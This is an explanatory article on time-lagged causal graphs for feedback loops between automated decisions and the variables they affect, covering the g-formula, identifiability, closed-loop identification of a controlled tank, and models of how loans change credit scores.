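# Time-lagged causal graphs for feedback between automated decisions and the variables they affect

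## Causal graphs drawn over time: the background

A time-lagged causal graph is a diagram of causes and effects in which every variable appears once per time step and arrows between steps point only forward in time. It can represent systems with feedback, which often include automated decisions about people. For example, a bank's software might use an applicant's credit score to grant or refuse a loan. The decision affects the applicant's finances, which change the score the software uses when the same person applies again.

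If a causal graph has a single node for the score and a single node for the decision, one arrow runs from score to decision and another runs back, forming a cycle. The standard theory of causal graphs covers only acyclic graphs, in which no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. In *Causal Inference*, a textbook with roots in epidemiology, Hernán and Robins (2024) remove the cycle by giving each variable a separate node at each time. Each decision then affects the next measurement, which affects the next decision, so the arrows only run forward in time.

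Unrolling the loan example gives each changeable variable one copy per time step. The score and any other changeable attributes become X_1, X_2, X_3 and so on, and the decisions become D_1, D_2, D_3. A protected attribute such as race or sex, written S, stays fixed and needs only one copy. Each arrow of the circle then connects the corresponding copies. The software reads the current score, so an arrow runs from X_t to D_t. The decision changes the next score, so an arrow runs from D_t to X_(t+1). Scores also persist, so another arrow runs from X_t to X_(t+1). An arrow from S to X_1 shows that groups enter the process with different scores for historical reasons.

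```
S ---> X_1 ------> X_2 ------> X_3
        |        /  |        /  |
        v      /    v      /    v
       D_1 ---     D_2 ---     D_3
```

The diagonal lines run upward from each decision, D_t, to the next score, X_(t+1). If the records include an outcome Y_t, such as repayment, it is placed between D_t and X_(t+1). The simple drawing omits Y_t and uses the diagonal line to represent the path through it.

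Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, use almost this graph for repeated lending, with an extra arrow from S to every decision because their model may take the protected attribute as an input. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, also let S directly affect every later score. The strong claims in a causal graph are its missing arrows. Leaving out an arrow from S to X_3 assumes that group membership affects the third score only through the earlier scores and decisions.

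### Equations, interventions and identifiability

Behind the arrows stand structural equations, one for each variable, which give its value as a function of its direct causes and some noise:

X_1 = f_1(S, U_1)

D_t = h(X_t, V_t)

X_(t+1) = f(X_t, D_t, U_(t+1))

The U and V terms represent all influences not shown in the graph. The function h is the decision rule, often a trained model. If the rule is a cut-off on the score, V_t is not needed because the score alone determines the decision.

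Neither h nor f has a time index, so the same mechanisms operate at every step. This assumption, called time-invariance, does not require the scores to keep the same distribution. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on causal analysis of time series, illustrates the difference with a random walk, in which each value equals the last one plus fresh noise. The equation never changes, yet the spread of the values grows without limit. For a bank, the assumption matters most for f, because a forecast of a new rule's effects based on records of an old one is sound only if scores respond to loans in the same way after the rule changes. A recession would violate this condition, and so might applicants who learn to game the new model.

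An intervention is a change to one of the equations. A hard intervention sets a variable to a fixed value regardless of its usual causes. Judea Pearl's notation do(D_2 = 1) means that the constant 1 replaces the equation for D_2, so everybody gets the second loan and the arrow from X_2 to D_2 disappears. This differs from looking only at the people who actually got a second loan. Those borrowers mostly had good scores beforehand, so their later scores reflect both the effect of the loan and the earlier scores that led to it.

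A soft intervention replaces the function h with another function, such as one with a lower cut-off. The decision still depends on the score, but in a different way. Creager and colleagues call this a policy intervention. Deploying a new model is a soft intervention at every step, and Hu and Zhang treat it as one.

Records can reveal the effect of an intervention only if that effect is identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the observed data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. Identifiability does not depend on sample size. If two sets of structural equations satisfy the same assumptions and produce the same distribution of records, but predict different outcomes under a new decision rule, more records of the same kind will not show which prediction is correct.

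Identifiability often fails because the data lack overlap, which epidemiologists call positivity. Overlap means that each decision of interest has some chance of occurring for every kind of person. In a sequence of decisions, this must hold at each step, for every history of scores and decisions that can arise. Hernán and Robins note that the condition is weaker if only a particular new rule is of interest, because the records then need to contain only the decisions that rule would produce.

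### What the drawing takes for granted

In a time-lagged causal graph, no arrow points backward in time. This rule is hard to dispute as physics, but a graph built from database dates can break it, because a score dated March may reflect a payment missed in January. The dates used in the graph have to be those on which the events happened.

The lag of an arrow is the number of time steps between a cause and its direct effect. In the loan graph, the arrows between steps have lag 1, and the arrow from X_t to D_t has lag 0. A default that stays on a credit file for years might require longer arrows, such as a lag-3 arrow from D_1 to X_4. Whoever draws the graph must choose a maximum lag, and variables from further back can then affect the current step only through more recent variables.

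The time step must also be short enough that no cycle remains within it. If a bank makes decisions every week but an analyst has one row of data per year, each row covers several rounds of scoring and lending, so the score and the decision seem to cause each other. Butler and colleagues describe the same effect in recorded signals. If the sampling is too coarse, a delayed effect appears as a link within a single time step, and methods for learning the graph may get its direction wrong. *Inferring extended summary causal graphs from observational time series* (2022) points out that the delay still exists in reality, even though the data no longer show it. In practice, how often decisions are made usually suggests the time step. Hernán and Robins, for example, consider monthly steps adequate for patients who see a doctor once a month or less.

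Under time-invariance, a window graph, which covers just enough steps to show every arrow once, contains the same information as the full graph. The original circle is called the summary graph in this literature, and it is the only one of these graphs that may contain cycles. Terminology varies a good deal between fields. According to *Projecting infinite time series graphs to finite marginal graphs using number theory* (2023), other authors call the full unrolled graph a time series graph, a full time graph or a time series chain graph.

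### Where the graph comes from

Most graphs of automated decisions come from knowledge of the process. A bank knows which inputs its software reads, so it knows which arrows go into D_t. The arrows out of D_t are harder to determine because they represent how loans affect people. Hu and Zhang assume their graph and refer to learning algorithms as a way to obtain one from data.

The best-known family of such algorithms originated with the climate researcher Jakob Runge and his collaborators. Their method, PCMCI, begins by treating every variable, at every lag up to the maximum, as a possible cause of every present variable. It then tests whether each candidate and its supposed effect remain statistically dependent when other strong candidates are held fixed, and deletes the candidate if they do not. A second round repeats the test with the likely causes of both variables held fixed, because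 a series that closely resembles its own past produces false links. Every arrow that spans at least one time step points from the earlier variable to the later one. *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, 2020) extends the method to links within a single time step, whose direction can be determined from the data only in some cases.

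These algorithms need strong assumptions. *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (2017) proves that PCMCI finds the true graph given unlimited data, but the proof requires that no hidden variable drives two recorded ones and that dependencies stay the same over time. It also requires faithfulness, which means that two variables are statistically independent only where the graph separates them. Automated decisions can violate faithfulness. If a fixed cut-off computes D_t from X_t, everyone with the same score gets the same decision, so no test can find a remaining dependence between D_t and X_(t+1) once X_t is held fixed. The algorithm would then delete the arrow from the decision to the next score, which closes the feedback loop. For such systems, discovery from data can supplement knowledge of the process but is a poor replacement for it.

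Feedback can also be drawn as a loop, in a notation designed for loops. Lam (2024), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that acyclic graphs cannot represent feedback loops and instead uses system dynamics, a field that models feedback directly. This limitation applies to graphs with one node per variable, and unrolling the graph over time removes it. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, use block diagrams from control engineering, in which boxes are processes and arrows are the signals between them. Loop diagrams are compact, and experts find them easier to supply than graphs with explicit lags, but they omit timing. According to the survey *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023), a summary graph does not always support predictions about interventions, which are the reason for drawing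 a causal graph.

### Computing the effect of a new rule

Suppose a bank holds records from an old rule and wants to know how scores would stand two decisions ahead under a new one. Write π(d | x) for the chance that the new rule takes decision d for a person with attributes x. The probability of one particular history under the new rule is

P(x_1) × π(d_1 | x_1) × P(x_2 | x_1, d_1) × π(d_2 | x_2) × P(x_3 | x_2, d_2)

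Summing this product over all values of x_1, d_1, x_2 and d_2 gives the probability of each final score x_3. The π factors come from the new rule, which the bank chooses. The bank estimates the other factors, the starting distribution and the transition probabilities, from its records. If the old rule's probabilities replace π, the product gives the distribution in the records.

This is the g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins published in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (1986). Robins was working on occupational exposures, where health and exposure influence each other. Workers who fall ill leave the job and stop accumulating exposure, so the most exposed can look healthy. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, trace the formula's later appearances under the names "manipulated density" and "truncated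 factorization". In the general formula, every factor depends on the entire history up to that point. The shorter version above works because some arrows are missing from the loan graph, so X_3 depends on the past only through X_2 and D_2.

The result has a causal meaning only under certain conditions. One is overlap, which means that the data must include every combination of x_1 and d_1 that the new rule would produce, because the formula uses P(x_2 | x_1, d_1) for each of them. Another is that no unrecorded factor influences both a decision and what happens later. Hospital data rarely satisfy this second condition with any certainty, because doctors act on impressions they don't record. A fully automated rule makes it easier to satisfy, provided that the bank has stored every input the software used, but makes overlap harder to achieve because software with a fixed cut-off never makes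 an exception.

Hidden factors can also prevent researchers from identifying the effects of some policies but not others. Hernán and Robins describe an HIV study in which an unrecorded clinic visit affects both the first treatment and the next measured blood count. If that measured count has no effect of its own on later health, researchers can still identify from the data the result of treating everyone at both times, but not the result of treating only those whose count has fallen. A decision rule also bases its decisions on what it measures, so its effects can be impossible to identify even when those of a blanket policy are identifiable.

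With many attributes and many steps, there are too many factors to tabulate. McGrath, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe the usual workaround in *gfoRmula*, a software paper. One first fits statistical models for the outcome and for each attribute given the past, then simulates a population step by step, drawing new attributes from the models and inserting at each step the decision that the rule of interest would make. The accuracy of the result depends on the models. Richardson and Rotnitzky report a weakness called the "null paradox", in which the estimated formula can indicate an effect where none exists. Robins developed further methods because of it.

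### Why ordinary adjustment fails

A more familiar approach is to regress the final outcome on both decisions, with the scores as control variables. This fails because X_2 is both an effect of D_1 and a cause of D_2. The score influenced who got the loan, so a fair comparison of people with different second decisions has to hold X_2 fixed. But doing so distorts the comparison of people with different first decisions.

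*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives two reasons why controlling for X_2 distorts the estimated effect of D_1. First, part of the effect of D_1 passes through X_2, and controlling for X_2 blocks that part. Second, X_2 usually has unrecorded causes, such as a family's savings, which become correlated with D_1 among people who share the same X_2. Someone whose score is low despite a first loan probably has weaker finances than someone whose score is equally low without one. If savings also influence the final outcome, the estimated effect of the loan includes the difference in outcomes due to savings.

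HIV treatment is the textbook case of this feedback. According to the review *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies*, until 2016 doctors started therapy only once a patient's count of CD4 immune cells fell below a threshold, and the therapy then raised the count. Hernán and Robins construct a hypothetical trial of 32,000 patients to show the size of the error. A coin flip determines who gets treatment in month 0. In month 1, patients get treatment with probability 0.4 if their CD4 count is high and 0.8 if it is low. The treatment raises the count but has no effect on the final health score, where higher is better.

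| Month 0 | CD4 count in month 1 | Patients untreated in month 1 | Patients treated in month 1 | Mean health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | High | 2,400 | 1,600 | 84 |
| Untreated | Low | 2,400 | 9,600 | 52 |
| Treated | High | 4,800 | 3,200 | 76 |
| Treated | Low | 1,600 | 6,400 | 44 |

Without adjustment, patients treated both times average 54.7 and patients never treated average 68.0, so treatment seems to lower the average by 13.3 points. Adjusting for the CD4 count means comparing treated and untreated patients within each count level. Among patients with a high count, the treated average 76 and the untreated 84. Among those with a low count, the averages are 44 and 52. Treatment now seems to lower the average by 8 points in both groups, but its true effect is zero. A more elaborate regression would not help, because the error comes from holding the count fixed, not from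 the form of the equation.

The g-formula instead weights each level of the count by how common it is after the first treatment decision being evaluated. Without the first treatment, a quarter of patients have a high count, so the result for "never treat" is 0.25 × 84 + 0.75 × 52 = 60. With it, half of patients have a high count, so the result for "always treat" is 0.5 × 76 + 0.5 × 44 = 60. The g-formula therefore gives a difference of zero from the same data.

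### A worked example with two scores

Let a credit score take only two values, low and high, and let half the people start high. The chance of a high score at the next step depends on the present score and the decision:

| Present score | No loan | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| High | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Under the present rule, 20% of low scorers and 80% of high scorers receive loans. A low scorer then has a high score next time with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16, and a high scorer with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.84. The next share of high scorers is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.50, the same as the current share, and it stays at 0.50 at every later step.

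If the bank now lends to 60% of low scorers and treats high scorers as before, the first probability rises to 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.28 and the second stays at 0.84. After one step the share of high scorers is 0.56. At the next step the new rule applies to a population with more high scorers, and the share becomes 0.44 × 0.28 + 0.56 × 0.84, or about 0.59. The share stops rising when as many people move up as fall back, at 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.16), which is about 0.64. A study that covered only the first step would measure a gain of 6 percentage points, while the eventual gain is about 14.

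This assumes that the bank knows the four numbers in the table. Suppose its old rule lent only to high scorers. Then no low scorer ever received a loan, and the bank's records can't reveal the 0.4. If the bank lent to everyone, the next share of high scorers would be 0.5 × p + 0.5 × 0.9, where p is the missing number. Since p could be anywhere between 0 and 1, the share could be anywhere between 0.45 and 0.95. The true value is 0.65, but the bank couldn't rule out a fall from the present 0.50.

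The uncertainty grows over a longer horizon. If the bank went on lending to everyone, the share would settle at p / (p + 0.1), which could be anything from 0 to 0.91. More records from the old rule would not narrow this range; only assumptions or new kinds of data could. If the bank assumes that a loan never harms a low scorer's prospects, then p is at least 0.1 and the next-step share is at least 0.50. If it assumes that a loan helps low scorers exactly as much as high scorers, and the old rule refused enough high scorers to measure that benefit as 0.3, then p is 0.4 and the share is identifiable, but only under an assumption that the bank cannot test with its records. In linear systems, a fixed rule can hide an effect even more thoroughly, as in the case of an industrial controller.

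### Five places where a loop can close

In the loan graph, a decision affects the future only through the applicant's score, but real systems have more routes. Pagan and colleagues divide automated decision-making into stages: a person enters the system, has certain true characteristics, and shows measurable features and an outcome; a model then assesses the person, which leads to a decision. They then ask which stage the decision feeds back into. A review of 24 papers found five feedback loops.

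| Loop | Arrow that crosses from step t to step t+1 | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | From D_t to who is present at t+1 | Members of a group with many refusals stop applying |
| Individual | From D_t to the person's true characteristics at t+1 | A loan changes the actual ability to repay |
| Feature | From D_t to the measured attributes X_(t+1) | The credit score falls after a default |
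| ML model | From D_t, through the training data, to the decision rule at t+1 | The bank learns about repayment only from those it lent to |
| Outcome | From Y_t, which D_t has altered, to the decision rule at t+1 | A high interest rate makes default more likely, and the default enters the training data |

The last two loops require adding the decision rule to the graph as a variable. Once a bank retrains its model, the rule has a copy at each time step, with arrows running into it from earlier data. The outcome loop is also unusual because the decision affects an outcome within the same step, namely whether this loan is repaid. Pagan and colleagues stress that there is no loop unless something later uses that outcome, typically the next round of training.

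Individual and feature loops are hard to tell apart in data, even though the distinction is clear in theory. A student who prepares for an admission test may learn something useful for college or may only learn how to do better on the test. Pagan and colleagues observe that many papers describe a change in qualification when their models change only the measured features that reflect it. Both loops have versions that Pagan and colleagues call adversarial, in which people respond strategically to the rule. For example, someone who opens several credit lines to look like a better borrower has changed only X_(t+1).

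All five loops can operate together in lending, and their effects on bias differ. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommendation platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, one less interested in the recommended item than the other. In the sampling version, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers joined the two groups in proportion to their current size. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89. In the feature version, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest, but the loop gradually corrected the error because each recommendation produced new, accurate information about what users wanted. The parameters were invented, so the figures are not estimates for any real platform, but the second simulation is a counterexample to the common view that feedback always makes bias worse.

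## An industrial controller: why a fixed rule's effect cannot be recovered from its own records

Control engineers met the problem of missing overlap in its barest form. Consider a tank whose temperature a controller keeps near a target. Let x(t) be the temperature at step t, in degrees above the target, and let u(t) be the cooling that the controller applies, where negative values mean heating. The next temperature depends on both:

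x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + noise

Without cooling, a fraction a of any deviation would remain one step later. Each unit of cooling changes the next temperature by b degrees. The noise at each step is independent of everything before it. The controller always applies the same rule, u(t) = k x(t), where the constant k is called the gain. Here, x corresponds to the score in the loan graph and u to the decision, while k specifies the decision rule.

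### One sum for two unknowns

Putting the rule into the plant equation gives

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b k x(t) + noise = (a + bk) x(t) + noise

All we can learn about a and b from the records is therefore a + bk, the share of a deviation that remains while the controller is running. Suppose that a = 0.8, b = −0.5 and k = 0.6, so a + bk = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A tank with a = 0.5 and b = 0 would produce records with the same distribution, and so would one with a = 1.1 and b = −1. Cooling does nothing in the tank with b = 0, where the temperature settles by itself, but in the tank with a = 1.1 a deviation grows unless the controller counteracts it.

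| Tank | Share remaining at k = 0.6 | At k = 0.2 | At k = 1 | Controller off (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.8, b = −0.5 (true) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| a = 0.5, b = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a = 1.1, b = −1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

An engineer who wants to raise the gain to 1 gets three different forecasts from three models that fit the old records equally well. Switching the controller off would be safe for two of the tanks, but in the third every deviation would grow by 10% per step.

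Under a new gain k′, the remaining share is a + bk′ = (a + bk) + b(k′ − k). The records determine a + bk, but b(k′ − k) is the unknown effect of cooling multiplied by the change in gain, so the uncertainty of a forecast grows in proportion to the size of that change. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976), a survey of the field, works through almost the same example and shows that adding any number γ to b and subtracting γk from a leaves the fit unchanged. Knowing k does not help, because there is still only one equation for the two unknowns a and b.

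A period under a different gain supplies the missing equation. With k = 0.2 the records yield a sum of 0.7, so

a + 0.6b = 0.5

a + 0.2b = 0.7

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.4b = −0.2, so b = −0.5 and a = 0.8. The calculation relies on time-invariance because a or b would differ between the equations if the tank had changed between the two periods.

### Why more records do not help

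A longer record under k = 0.6 makes the estimate of the sum more precise but does not narrow the range of possible values for b. The estimate's standard error is about 0.09 after 100 steps and about 0.009 after 10,000. A regression of x(t+1) on x(t) and u(t) has no unique solution for the same reason, since one regressor is exactly 0.6 times the other.

Looking further ahead doesn't separate a from b either. A share (a + bk)² of the deviation remains after two steps and (a + bk)³ after three, so every horizon depends only on the same sum, a + bk. Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues, in *Identification and the information matrix*, call data informative if no two different models make identical predictions on them. By that definition, records from one fixed gain are uninformative about a and b, however long the records are. This holds for a memoryless controller like the one above, but a controller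 that also reacts to earlier readings or settings can make a and b identifiable, as the section on a video platform explains.

Some estimation methods still return an answer, which can be badly wrong. Correlation and spectral methods measure how two signals move together without assuming which one drives the other. In the tank, x(t) always equals u(t)/0.6, so each extra unit of cooling goes with a temperature 1.67 degrees higher. Such a method therefore estimates the inverse of the controller's rule instead of the effect of cooling. Goodwin, Aguero and colleagues (2008) report a real case from a continuous caster, a machine that turns molten metal into a solid strand. Their estimates were strongly biased towards the negative inverse of the controller, so in a later experiment they added an outside signal to the controller's output.

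### What control engineers established in the 1970s

By the early 1970s, engineers often had to build models using data from plants that they could not safely run without control. Box and MacGregor (1974), in *The Analysis of Closed-Loop Dynamic-Stochastic Systems*, warned that standard methods for plants without feedback can produce incorrect models when applied to such data. Gustavsson and colleagues then found that, for a linear plant, identifiability can fail only if the feedback is linear, unchanging and free of noise. Engineers can therefore estimate a and b separately in a linear plant if the rule is non-linear, a possibility discussed further in the section on risk predictions.

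Their main theorem covers linear controllers, with or without outside signals, and assumes a delay of at least one step somewhere in the loop. The tank meets this requirement because u(t) affects x(t+1) and not x(t). One way to guarantee that the plant is identifiable, whatever the feedback, is for engineers to add as many independent outside signals as the plant has inputs. Each signal must be persistently exciting, which means that no value in it is an exact linear function of the values around it. White noise meets this condition.

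For the tank, a coin flip is enough. Let the controller set u(t) = 0.6 x(t) + v(t), where v(t) is +0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability. Then

x(t+1) = (a + 0.6b) x(t) + b v(t) + noise

A regression on x(t) and v(t) now estimates b directly. If the noise has a standard deviation of one degree, 10,000 steps estimate b with a standard error of 0.05, and the coin flips raise the variance of the temperature by only 1%. With the coin flips in the data, a longer record makes the estimate more precise.

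Engineers can also do without outside signals by switching between controllers. Gustavsson and colleagues show that a plant with n_u inputs and n_y outputs needs at least 1 + n_u/n_y different linear controllers, each in use for a lasting share of the time. If the number is large enough, a suitable choice of controllers always exists. A plant with one input and one output needs two controllers, which only have to differ. A plant with two inputs and one output needs three, because it has three unknowns in place of a and b. In *MPC closed-loop identification without excitation*, Zhu, Yan and Zhu apply switching to model predictive control, a common industrial method in which the controller plans several steps ahead. They change the weight that the controller gives to its inputs, which reduces the cost of a test.

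### When a delay is enough

With one fixed controller and no outside signal, everything depends on delays and on the complexity of the controller. Suppose that cooling takes an extra step to reach the tank, so the plant equation contains u(t−1) in place of u(t). Under u(t) = k x(t) it becomes

x(t+1) = a x(t) + bk x(t−1) + noise

An engineer can now estimate two separate coefficients from the records, 0.8 and −0.3, and if she knows that k = 0.6, she can divide −0.3 by 0.6 to get b = −0.5. The delay makes it possible to separate the effect of the cooling from the effect of the temperature that triggered it.

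Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived the necessary and sufficient condition for plants with one input and one output. In the form that Gustavsson and colleagues give, the plant is identifiable exactly when

max(n_F − n_B, n_G + m − n_A) ≥ n_P

Here n_A and n_B count the past outputs and past inputs in the plant equation, and m is the delay beyond the usual single step. The controller uses the current output, n_G past outputs and n_F of its own past settings. The term n_P counts the factors that the noise model shares with the equation of the whole loop, and is zero if the noise is new at every step. The tank has n_A = n_B = 1 and n_F = n_G = 0, so the condition fails without extra delay because the left side is −1, but setting m = 1 raises the left side to 0, which satisfies the condition.

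A controller that minimizes the variance of the output needs a longer delay, with m at least n_C + 1, where n_C is the number of past noise terms in the plant equation.

Engineers cannot confirm from the plant's data that the condition holds. The same coefficients, 0.8 and −0.3, would also arise in a tank where cooling has no effect and the temperature depends on its own last two values. Gustavsson and colleagues stress that engineers must know the plant's true structure in advance, because they cannot validate it afterwards from the records. A bank could similarly assume that a loan affects the score only after a known delay, but it could not test that assumption with its own records.

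If an engineer samples a process more often, the same delay in seconds spans more steps. Shardt and Huang, in *Minimal Required Excitation for Closed-Loop Identification*, simulated a heated tank with a delay of 30 seconds and a time constant (a measure of how slowly the tank responds) of 200 seconds. Without outside changes, the estimates were accurate only for sampling intervals up to 30 seconds. Even where estimation was possible, changing the target temperature once reduced the standard deviation of the estimated time constant from about 90 seconds to about 5.5. Faster sampling cannot help if the process has no delay.

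### The price of finding out

Feedback can make an experiment more accurate when the variance of the output must stay below a limit. Gustavsson and colleagues analysed a plant much like the tank to find which experiment gives the most accurate estimates under such a limit. Two designs tied for best. One uses the controller that minimises the variance and adds white noise, and the other uses each of two controllers for half the time. Except in a degenerate case, no experiment without feedback is as accurate, because tight control leaves more room under the limit for deliberate variation.

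They also compared two trials on a fully loaded supertanker of 255,000 tons. In one, the crew steered for 78 minutes without automatic feedback. In the other, a controller held the course for 59 minutes while an added disturbance moved the rudder. The variance of the heading was only a quarter as large under control, yet the models estimated from the two trials were similar and had comparable accuracy. A laboratory experiment with a ball on a tilting bar required feedback, because the ball would otherwise have rolled off.

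Sometimes an engineer does not need a and b separately. Box and MacGregor (1976), in *Parameter Estimation with Closed-Loop Operating data*, distinguish between estimating all the parameters of a plant and estimating only the functions of them that appear in the control equation. In the tank, the temperature varies least if a + bk = 0, which requires a gain of −a/b = 1.6. If the controller already runs at 1.6, the records show a sum of zero, and every pair (a, b) consistent with them, with b ≠ 0, gives the same best gain. The engineer can then confirm from the records that the rule is the best of its kind, but can't determine the effect of the cooling or predict the result of any other gain.

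These results all concern linear systems with few variables. No one can write a transfer equation for how a bank's applicants respond, so the exact counts do not apply to lending. Random variation is still useful there because it creates overlap whatever form the equations take.

### Why tests cannot tell which arrow is real

The ambiguity in the regression also affects a discovery algorithm. Two arrows could run into x(t+1), one from x(t) and one from u(t). The true tank has both, but the sum would still be 0.5 with only the arrow from x(t) (a = 0.5, b = 0) or only the arrow from u(t) (a = 0, b = 0.83).

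As with the fixed lending cut-off, holding x(t) fixed leaves no variation in u(t), so u(t) appears unrelated to x(t+1) in the conditional-independence tests that such algorithms use. Likewise, x(t) appears unrelated to x(t+1) when u(t) is held fixed. An algorithm that deletes arrows as it goes may keep whichever arrow it tests last. One that runs both tests before deleting either arrow may remove both and leave x(t+1) without a cause. Time order does not show which arrows to keep, because both u(t) and x(t) come before x(t+1).

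Under a lending cut-off, the algorithm loses only the arrow from the decision, because many scores lead to the same decision and the tests can still detect the arrow from the score. Coin flips would solve the problem in both systems by making the decision vary among cases with the same x(t). Pooling records from two different gains or cut-offs would also solve it, although the cut-offs create variation only for scores between them.

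### Missing overlap and hidden common causes

The time-lagged causal graph of the tank has arrows from x(t) to u(t), from x(t) to x(t+1) and from u(t) to x(t+1). There are no hidden confounders, so by the usual rules for causal graphs the effect of u(t) is identifiable. One can compare different settings at the same temperature and then average over temperatures. But the records contain no such comparisons, because the controller always chooses the same setting at a given temperature. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, note that this lack of overlap is unavoidable when the action is an exact function of the variables that must be held fixed. The problem isn't visible in the graph, which would look the same if the controller partly randomized its settings.

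Hidden common causes are a separate problem, and a graph can show them. Suppose a human operator sets the cooling and increases it on hot afternoons, when the weather also warms the tank. If nobody records the weather, it is a hidden common cause of u(t) and x(t+1), usually marked with a two-headed arrow. Overlap may well hold here, because the operator chooses different settings at the same tank temperature. But comparing those settings mixes the effect of the cooling with that of the weather.

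For a finite graph with hidden common causes, the Causal ID algorithm decides whether the graph makes an effect identifiable. It searches for a hedge, a pattern of ordinary and two-headed arrows that exists exactly when the effect is not identifiable. But an unrolled graph may have no natural beginning or end. Variables later than the outcome can be ignored, but a hedge can include variables from before the intervention. Jahn, Karnik and Schulman (2025), in *Causal Identification in Time Series Models*, give an example where the intervention is at step 1, the outcome is at step 2, and the hedge includes a variable from step 0. Someone who started the graph at the intervention would miss this hedge and wrongly conclude that the effect is identifiable.

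Jahn and colleagues proved that a finite stretch is always enough. If w is the number of variables per step and L the maximum lag, including that of hidden common causes, one needs to look back at most

C = L × 2^(Lw) × (Lw + 1)^(2Lw + 2)

steps before the intervention. The same number limits the search forward. If an effect is not identifiable at some distant horizon, it is also not identifiable at some horizon of at most C steps, so checking the shorter horizons covers all of them. The proof uses the repetition in the graph. A very long hedge must show the same pattern of connections at two different times, and cutting out the piece between them leaves a shorter hedge.

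The bound C is large. With two variables per step and a maximum lag of 1, it is 2,916 steps, or 243 years of monthly decisions. With three variables, it is 524,288 steps. Jahn and colleagues present it as a first general bound and expect that many graphs need far less. They also constructed graphs in which a variable's effect is identifiable at every distance up to w/3 − 1 steps but not at some greater distance, so the necessary stretch sometimes grows at least in proportion to w. Their criterion assumes that the arrows stay the same over time, but not the equations. An effect that fails the criterion might therefore still be identifiable if the equations also stay the same.

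### When only the loop diagram is known

Experts often know that two variables influence each other but not at which lags. In *Identifiability of total effects from abstractions of time series causal graphs*, Assaad, Devijver and colleagues (2023) study when total effects can be identified from such incomplete knowledge. They call an effect identifiable if a single formula, computed from observed data, is correct for every unrolled graph that fits the simplified graph. They assume that there are no hidden common causes and that the causal relationships stay constant over time.

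Whether an effect can be identified from a diagram depends on whether the diagram separates the past from the present. An extended summary graph has one node for each variable's past and one for its present, so it shows which effects occur within a time step but not the exact lags of delayed effects. Assaad and colleagues proved that the total effect of one variable at one time on another is always identifiable from such a graph. Adjusting for every possible direct cause of the intervened variable, at all lags up to the maximum, is enough to identify it.

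Assaad and colleagues give only sufficient conditions for identifying an effect from the plain loop diagram. In lending, for example, if the score at step t determines the decision at step t, an analyst has to adjust for that score to estimate the decision's effect on the next score. If the decision instead changed the score within the same step, adjusting for it would block part of the effect. The loop diagram allows both possibilities, and no single adjustment works for both. A bank knows that its software reads the score before deciding, but the loop diagram leaves out that order. According to Assaad and colleagues, Eichler and Didelez had already shown that the loop diagram is enough when no effects occur within a step.

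These theorems also assume a positive distribution, a strong form of overlap that neither a fixed gain nor a fixed cut-off satisfies. They cover only a change to one variable at one time, whereas a new decision rule changes every later decision as well.

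## Credit scores after a loan decision: from one step to many

Nobody knows the exact equation by which a loan changes a credit score, so lending researchers usually assume one. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) assumes a very simple equation that many later studies have reused. The paper examines whether lending rules meant to protect a disadvantaged group improve that group's scores after one round of loans.

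### One loan and one change of score

In this model, an applicant with score x would repay a loan with probability ρ(x), which rises with the score. The bank lends to everyone above a threshold and can set a different threshold for each group. When a borrower repays, the bank earns 1 unit and the borrower's score rises by 75 points. When a borrower defaults, the bank loses 4 units and the score falls by 150 points. Refused applicants keep their old score. The expected profit from a loan, u(x), and the expected change in the borrower's score, Δ(x), are then

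u(x) = ρ(x) − 4 × (1 − ρ(x))

Δ(x) = 75 × ρ(x) − 150 × (1 − ρ(x))

The bank breaks even on borrowers who repay with probability 0.8, but a loan raises the expected score of anyone who repays with probability above two-thirds. Liu and colleagues also tried a loss of 10 units per default, which raises the bank's break-even point to about 0.91.

| Chance of repayment | Profit if a default costs 4 | Profit if a default costs 10 | Expected change in score |
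|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.45 | +64 |
| 0.85 | 0.25 | −0.65 | +41 |
| 0.70 | −0.50 | −2.30 | +8 |
| 0.50 | −1.50 | −4.50 | −38 |

Liu and colleagues proved that when every profitable loan also raises the borrower's expected score, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score. The bank still refuses some people whom a loan would help, such as those with a 70% chance of repaying.

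Suppose the bank lends to members of a group in order of credit score, starting with the highest. Each loan increases the group's average gain in score until the next borrower's chance of repayment falls to two-thirds. Further loans shrink the gain and may turn it into a loss. Liu and colleagues use the term "outcome curve" for the relation between the share of a group that gets loans and the change in the group's average score. Whether a lending rule helps or harms a group depends on where it places the group on this curve.

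### Fairness conditions applied to real scores

Liu and colleagues compared the profit-maximising thresholds with the most profitable thresholds that satisfy a fairness condition. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay. They used a sample of 301,536 credit scores from the credit bureau TransUnion in 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. The simulation covered Black and non-Hispanic white Americans, weighted at 18% and 82% of the population.

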